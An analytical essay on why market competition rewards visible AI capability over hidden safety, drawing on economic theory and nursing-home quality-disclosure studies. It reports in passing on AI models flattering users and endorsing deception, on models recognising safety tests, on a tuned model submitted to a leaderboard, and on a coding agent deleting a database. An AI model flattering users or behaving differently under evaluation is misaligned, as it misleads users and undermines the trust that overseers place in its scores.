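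Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear without government intervention. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. An insurer that excludes AI altogether gives buyers no information about which developer is safer.

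## What AI buyers reward when capability is visible and safety is hidden

Buyers can compare the prices of AI models, and they can judge capability fairly well by trying each model on their own work and looking up its scores on public tests. They mostly can't judge safety. Firms improve what buyers respond to, so tougher competition gives them more reason to work on capability. If safety work needs the same money, time and staff, firms may shift them to capability. But if work on capability also makes a model safer, safety can improve even though no buyer rewards it.

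### Effort goes where the reward is

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem inside organisations. One of their examples is the American dispute over tying teachers' pay to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989 a geography teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her rating.

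In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the strain of working depends only on the total. A higher reward for one task then draws effort away from the others. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker an employer should make the rewards for tasks that compete with it for the worker's attention. A fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure some of the output precisely. This may be why a magazine pays a freelance writer by the word but gives a staff reporter a salary.

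In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested the idea on 126 workers in Chinese factories. A bonus for each piece led the workers to make more pieces at the expense of quality, which did not affect the bonus.

Customers who see only capability reward an AI developer in much the same way. An employer who notices that quality is suffering can reduce the bonus, but no single customer can make a developer's sales depend less on capability.

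Suppose a developer has 100 engineers. If x work on capability and y on safety, the product is worth √x + √y to a customer, so customers would do best with 50 engineers on each. The developer still gives hidden safety half the weight customers would, perhaps because of its employees' consciences or the risk of exposure. Its gain from capability is g√x, where g is larger if customers switch more readily to a more capable rival. It maximises g√x + 0.5√y, so it assigns 4g² engineers to capability for each one on safety.

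| Strength of competition on capability (g) | Engineers on capability | Engineers on safety | Value customers see | Value they don't see | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 94 | 6 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 97 | 3 | 9.9 | 1.6 | 11.5 |

As competition gets stronger, the developer moves engineers from safety to capability, so customers see the product improve while its value to them falls. This result depends on the number of engineers being fixed. If the developer could hire as many equally good engineers as it liked at a constant wage, stronger competition would enlarge the capability team and leave the safety team unchanged.

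A company can hire staff for safety work more easily than it can make up the time the work takes. Askell and colleagues point out that safety work hurts a company most when being first to release a system is valuable. They add that this advantage is often weak, because later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Safety can also limit the product itself, as when a carmaker caps the speed of a self-driving car.

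The outcome changes if the same work improves both capability and safety. Suppose each capability engineer also improves safety a quarter as much as a safety engineer would. Even if all 100 engineers work on capability, the product is then as safe as 25 safety engineers would make it, which is safer than in any row of the table. If competition leads the developer to hire another 100 capability engineers, the product becomes as safe as 50 safety engineers would make it. Training a model to follow instructions accurately probably improves safety in this way. Capability work probably helps much less with finding hidden goals, and more capable models may hide them better.

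Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies. An employer can give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, with strong rewards for the first group and a steady salary for the second, or restrict the activities that compete with the unmeasurable task. An AI developer could set up a separate safety team and reserve computing power for it, but customers can't see whether the team actually gets it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share.

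### When prices are easier to compare than quality

Visible prices can also crowd out quality. Dranove and Satterthwaite (1992), in *Monopolistic Competition When Price and Quality are Imperfectly Observable*, consider an industry of many firms with somewhat different products, where buyers search among sellers but observe both price and quality only roughly. Better information about either one can make the market work better or worse. They find that clearer prices do harm when they make price competition so intense, relative to competition on quality, that firms choose far too low a quality.

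The profit formula (p − c(q)) · D(p, q) gives a simplified version of this result without the search. A firm that chooses both price and quality to maximise profit stops improving its product where

c′(q) = D_q / |D_p|.

The marginal cost of quality then equals the response of demand to quality divided by its response to price. In the earlier example, a buyer values quality q at 10q, and producing one unit of the product at that quality costs q²/2. If buyers see quality as clearly as price, the firm chooses a quality of 10.

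Now suppose a price cut of 1 raises sales by 10%, while an improvement worth 1 to buyers raises them by only 5%, because buyers notice only part of it. The firm chooses a quality of 5, which costs 12.5, and charges 22.5 for a product worth 50. A price-comparison website then doubles buyers' response to price. The firm lowers quality to 2.5, which costs 3.1, and charges 8.1 for a product worth 25. The price falls by almost two thirds, but the buyer's gain (value minus price) drops from 27.5 to 16.9.

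Evidence from hospitals is roughly consistent with this. Gaynor (2006), in *What Do We Know About Competition and Quality in Health Care Markets?*, explains that in theory competition raises quality when a regulator fixes the price above the cost of treating one more patient, but can raise or lower it when hospitals set both price and quality. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, fixes the prices it pays hospitals, and most studies of its patients found higher quality where hospitals faced more competition. The results were mixed for privately insured patients, whose insurers negotiate prices.

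AI developers publish their prices, usually per million tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), so customers can compare them exactly. Capability scores allow only a rougher comparison, and safety is even harder to compare. If price competition increases, customers will probably get cheaper models before they get safer ones.

### What nursing homes did when scores appeared

In April 2002 the American government began publishing scores for nursing homes in six states, and by November it had extended them to the whole country. This let economists see what firms do when only some qualities become visible. The scores included the share of residents who needed help with daily activities. Inspectors continued to check about 190 aspects of each home, many of which the scores left out.

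Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that nursing homes improved on the measures included in their scores and got worse on others. Customers' choices became sensitive to the scores. Lu found no evidence that homes cut staff or other inputs related to quality, so they seem to have moved effort from unreported parts of care to reported ones.

*How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* (Lu) covers 5,434 nursing homes inspected in the first nine months of 2002. In the states that started disclosure early, the share of residents with bladder and bowel problems fell by about one percentage point, roughly a fifth of its average. But inspectors found about 1.2 more faults per visit. The additional faults concerned residents' quality of life and the homes' administration. Faults in medical and nursing care that the scores didn't cover stayed about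 the same. Lu argues that some unreported care benefits from the same work as the reported care, while other tasks compete with it for nurses' time.

Charities responded as businesses did, although they started with fewer faults. Those that relied more on donations did worse on unreported care. Ben-Ner, Karaca-Mandic and Ren (2012), in *Ownership and Quality in Markets with Asymmetric Information*, found that for-profit homes in Minnesota, where homes do not compete on price, provided lower quality, especially in ways that residents and their families could not easily observe. A seller's motives may therefore affect its hidden quality without protecting that quality once buyers start to look at scores.

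Lu cautions that the results do not show that overall quality fell. If the scores cover what matters most to residents' health, moving effort towards them could be an improvement.

Other researchers found less of a trade-off between reported and unreported clinical care. Across 13,683 nursing homes from 1999 to 2005, both improved on average after the scores appeared. Homes with high scores improved most on unreported care, while homes with low scores stayed the same or got worse. *Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care* covers the same years and compares homes that had to report with small homes that did not. Two of three reported measures improved, but avoidable returns to hospital, which homes did not report, did not improve significantly and sometimes became more common.

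These findings partly conflict, but Lu counted faults of every kind, including administrative ones, over a few months, whereas the study of 13,683 facilities covered clinical care over several years. Clinical care seems more likely than administration to depend on the same skills and staff as the clinical measures in the scores. Well-run homes may also have had enough spare capacity to improve everything at once.

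*Does Information Matter?* (Grabowski and Town, 2011) found that the scores had little overall effect on quality or demand, contrary to Lu on both. But homes facing more competition improved more than homes facing little. Competition therefore seems to have strengthened homes' response to what buyers could see, as the theory predicts.

Buyers may have paid little attention. Cheng (2023), in *Demand for Quality in the Presence of Information Frictions*, estimated the quality of Californian nursing homes from their residents' survival. A home one standard deviation better than average had a 2% lower death rate within 90 days, after adjusting for how ill its residents were. Yet demand for quality was very low on average.

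A simpler rating may have worked better. *Quality Reporting and Private Prices* (2014) found that after the government began giving nursing homes one to five stars, prices for patients who paid for themselves rose by 3.0% to 7.2% more at the top-ranked homes than at the bottom-ranked ones. The increases were larger where homes were fuller, so they reflect scarcity as well as what patients would pay for quality.

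Ratings also change how homes behave during inspections. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, used daily payroll records to follow homes through regular inspections. On the busiest day of an inspection, the average home added 10.2 hours of nurses' work and 6.6 hours of nursing assistants' work. Homes also admitted 9% fewer patients that day and temporarily sent more residents to hospital, which left more staff for each remaining resident. Almost all of these changes ended as soon as the inspectors left. Staffing rose more at for-profit homes, at homes with poor earlier ratings and in more competitive areas.

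The ratings overstated the quality of every home but still helped to rank them. Chen and Dillender compared patients who lived closer to a highly rated home with patients who lived closer to a poorly rated one. Staying in a highly rated home lowered the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. The link was stronger among homes that added fewer staff for inspections. However, the ratings explained only about a tenth of the differences in homes' effects on mortality.

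Safety scores may not rank AI models even that well, since some models recognise the tests. In testimony to the US Senate, Lu (2023) said that providers can also improve their scores by selecting easier patients. The study of nonprofit homes found no sign of this, partly because the published measures adjusted for how ill residents were. Scores for AI models based on customers' reports would need a similar adjustment, since a model used for riskier work will have more accidents.

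### What AI users choose

There is little direct evidence on what AI buyers would pay for safety, but there is some on what they like. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that the models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair a quarrel. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

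Buyers can experience flattery and still mistake it for quality. A developer that relies on users' ratings will therefore train its models to flatter, even if nobody intends it. However, the participants only reported what they would do, and the experiments were too short to show whether bad advice eventually put them off.

OpenAI went through something similar with a product already on sale. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, and three days later began withdrawing the update because it flattered users so much. The company explained that it had relied on a trial that went well with a small group of users, even though some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It also said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

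Users noticed within days what the trial had missed, because they could compare absurd replies in public. That kind of correction works for faults that anyone can recognise from a screenshot. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less, and many users demanded the old model back. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Some of the users who protested missed its warmth or had built their work around it, so the protest reflected more than a taste for flattery.

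Public rankings have the same weakness. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, in a popular ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers, and it came second. The version Meta released came 32nd when the ranking's operators tested it, so customers who chose Maverick for its rank would have received a different model from the one ranked second.

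Business customers have more reason to check what they buy, and more staff to do it. In mid-2025, a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures found that only 11% of companies had changed their AI supplier in the previous year. Two thirds had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and those that switched did so mainly for better performance, not lower prices. Menlo invests in Anthropic, and the survey is more than a year old. If the pattern still holds, price cuts will attract few business customers, which reduces the pressure that Dranove and Satterthwaite describe. Competition on capability still draws engineers away from safety, however, and a developer whose customers rarely leave has less to lose when a fault is discovered.

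### Companies that pay for accidents

How much buyers care about safety also depends on who is harmed by accidents. People who follow a chatbot's bad advice are harmed themselves, but often can't trace the harm to the advice. A company whose coding agent deletes a database finds out the same day. Someone who wants help with a fraud would pay extra for a model with weaker safeguards. Companies like the travel agencies in Tsoy's model fall between these cases, because they lose money when the chatbot they buy from a developer treats their customers badly.

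These agencies can add safety training of their own. The developer decides first how much general training to do, each agency then negotiates a fee, and finally the agencies do their own training and compete for customers. The amount of safety training behind each agency's chatbot, counting the useful part of the developer's work, is

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

Here b is the accident cost that training can remove, λ is the cost of a training example, β measures how quickly accidents fall as training grows, and A measures how much an agency's profit depends on its costs. The formula applies as long as the agencies do some training themselves.

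The table shows what this means for different numbers of agencies, assuming that their services are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and that doubling the training halves the accidents (β = 1). It is scaled so that the level two competing agencies choose equals 100.

| Number of agencies | Training each agency chooses | Training that maximises the industry's profit | Training that maximises profit plus customers' gains |
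|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 77 | 107 |
| 5 | 80 | 42 | 73 |
| 10 | 62 | 24 | 53 |

Each agency does more training than is best for the industry's profit, because having fewer accidents lowers its costs and lets it take customers from its rivals. The industry gains nothing when customers only switch agencies. But more competition does not make the chatbots safer in this example. With ten agencies, each earns less from a safer chatbot and does 38% less training than with two. The last column also leaves out any harm to customers from accidents that the agencies don't pay for. Counting that harm would not necessarily raise the best level of training, because a safer chatbot is cheaper to run, so agencies sell more and expose more customers to the accidents that remain.

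The developer can train far less than would be best, because its fees bring it only part of the benefit. It does a quarter of the best amount if the agencies pay a flat subscription, the developer gets half of the gains in each negotiation, and its general training transfers only moderately well to travel bookings (ρ = 0.5 in the paper's notation). As long as the agencies also train, they make up the difference and the chatbots end up just as safe, but each agency pays separately for work that the developer could have done once. If the developer charges by use, it trains even less, because higher running costs lead the agencies to sell less.

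Moving liability for accidents from the agencies to the developer makes no difference in this model, because the developer raises its fees. Increasing total liability gives everyone more reason to train, but it also discourages training by making the business less profitable. Tsoy expects competition between several developers to lower their fees without changing how much they spend on safety, provided that agencies can't easily switch developers. If agencies could switch easily, developers would compete on price until none made a profit.

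The agencies always know how much training the developer has done when they negotiate, so a safer model earns a higher fee. If they didn't know, the fee could not depend on training, and the developer would have no reason to do any. With β = 1, the formula implies that training would halve if the agencies bore only a quarter of the accident costs, and fall to a tenth if they bore only 1%.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that AI doesn't let one agency drive the others out of business. In an industry where AI could do that, an agency might reasonably adopt a capable model first and worry about accidents later.

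### Whether customers would reward alignment

Some people expect AI customers to reward alignment out of self-interest. A developer that could prove its models were aligned, in a way its rivals couldn't copy, would have something valuable to sell. Sceptics compare this with labels for good environmental or social practice, which raise a product's sales only a little. Optimists reply that an aligned model benefits its buyer, whereas the practices behind those labels mostly benefit other people.

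Sceptics also note that few customers seemed to react when OpenAI disbanded its safety team in 2024. That is weak evidence about the future, because models then could do little harm to their users, so customers had little selfish reason to care. A company that gives an agent access to its accounts has a much stronger reason. But self-interest only motivates customers to avoid harm to themselves. In the running example, a buyer who receives less than two fifths of the benefit of safety won't pay the extra 4 it costs.

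Customers might not be able to recognise alignment even if a developer achieved it. A proof might be so technical that only a few hundred people could check it, or nobody could. Optimists answer that customers could rely on a government institute or a regulator to check it for them. Evidence from nursing-home star ratings suggests that buyers respond to a simple official rating, though perhaps not enough. If a rating added 7% to the basic version's price of 15, the firm would earn about 1 more, well short of the extra cost of 4. Safety may cost AI developers a smaller share of the price than that. Developers would also focus on whatever the institute scored, so the rating would have to cover the properties that matter most, which are the hardest to test.

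Even customers who recognise an aligned model may not choose it, because they weigh safety against capability. In the running example, a buyer at competitive prices gains 11 from the safe version and 5 from the basic one. If a rival adds capability worth more than 6 to the basic version at no extra cost, a fully informed buyer will choose the rival's version. That choice is sensible if the buyer bears all the losses from accidents. If half of those losses fall on other people, extra capability worth just over 1 is enough to make the buyer choose the rival.
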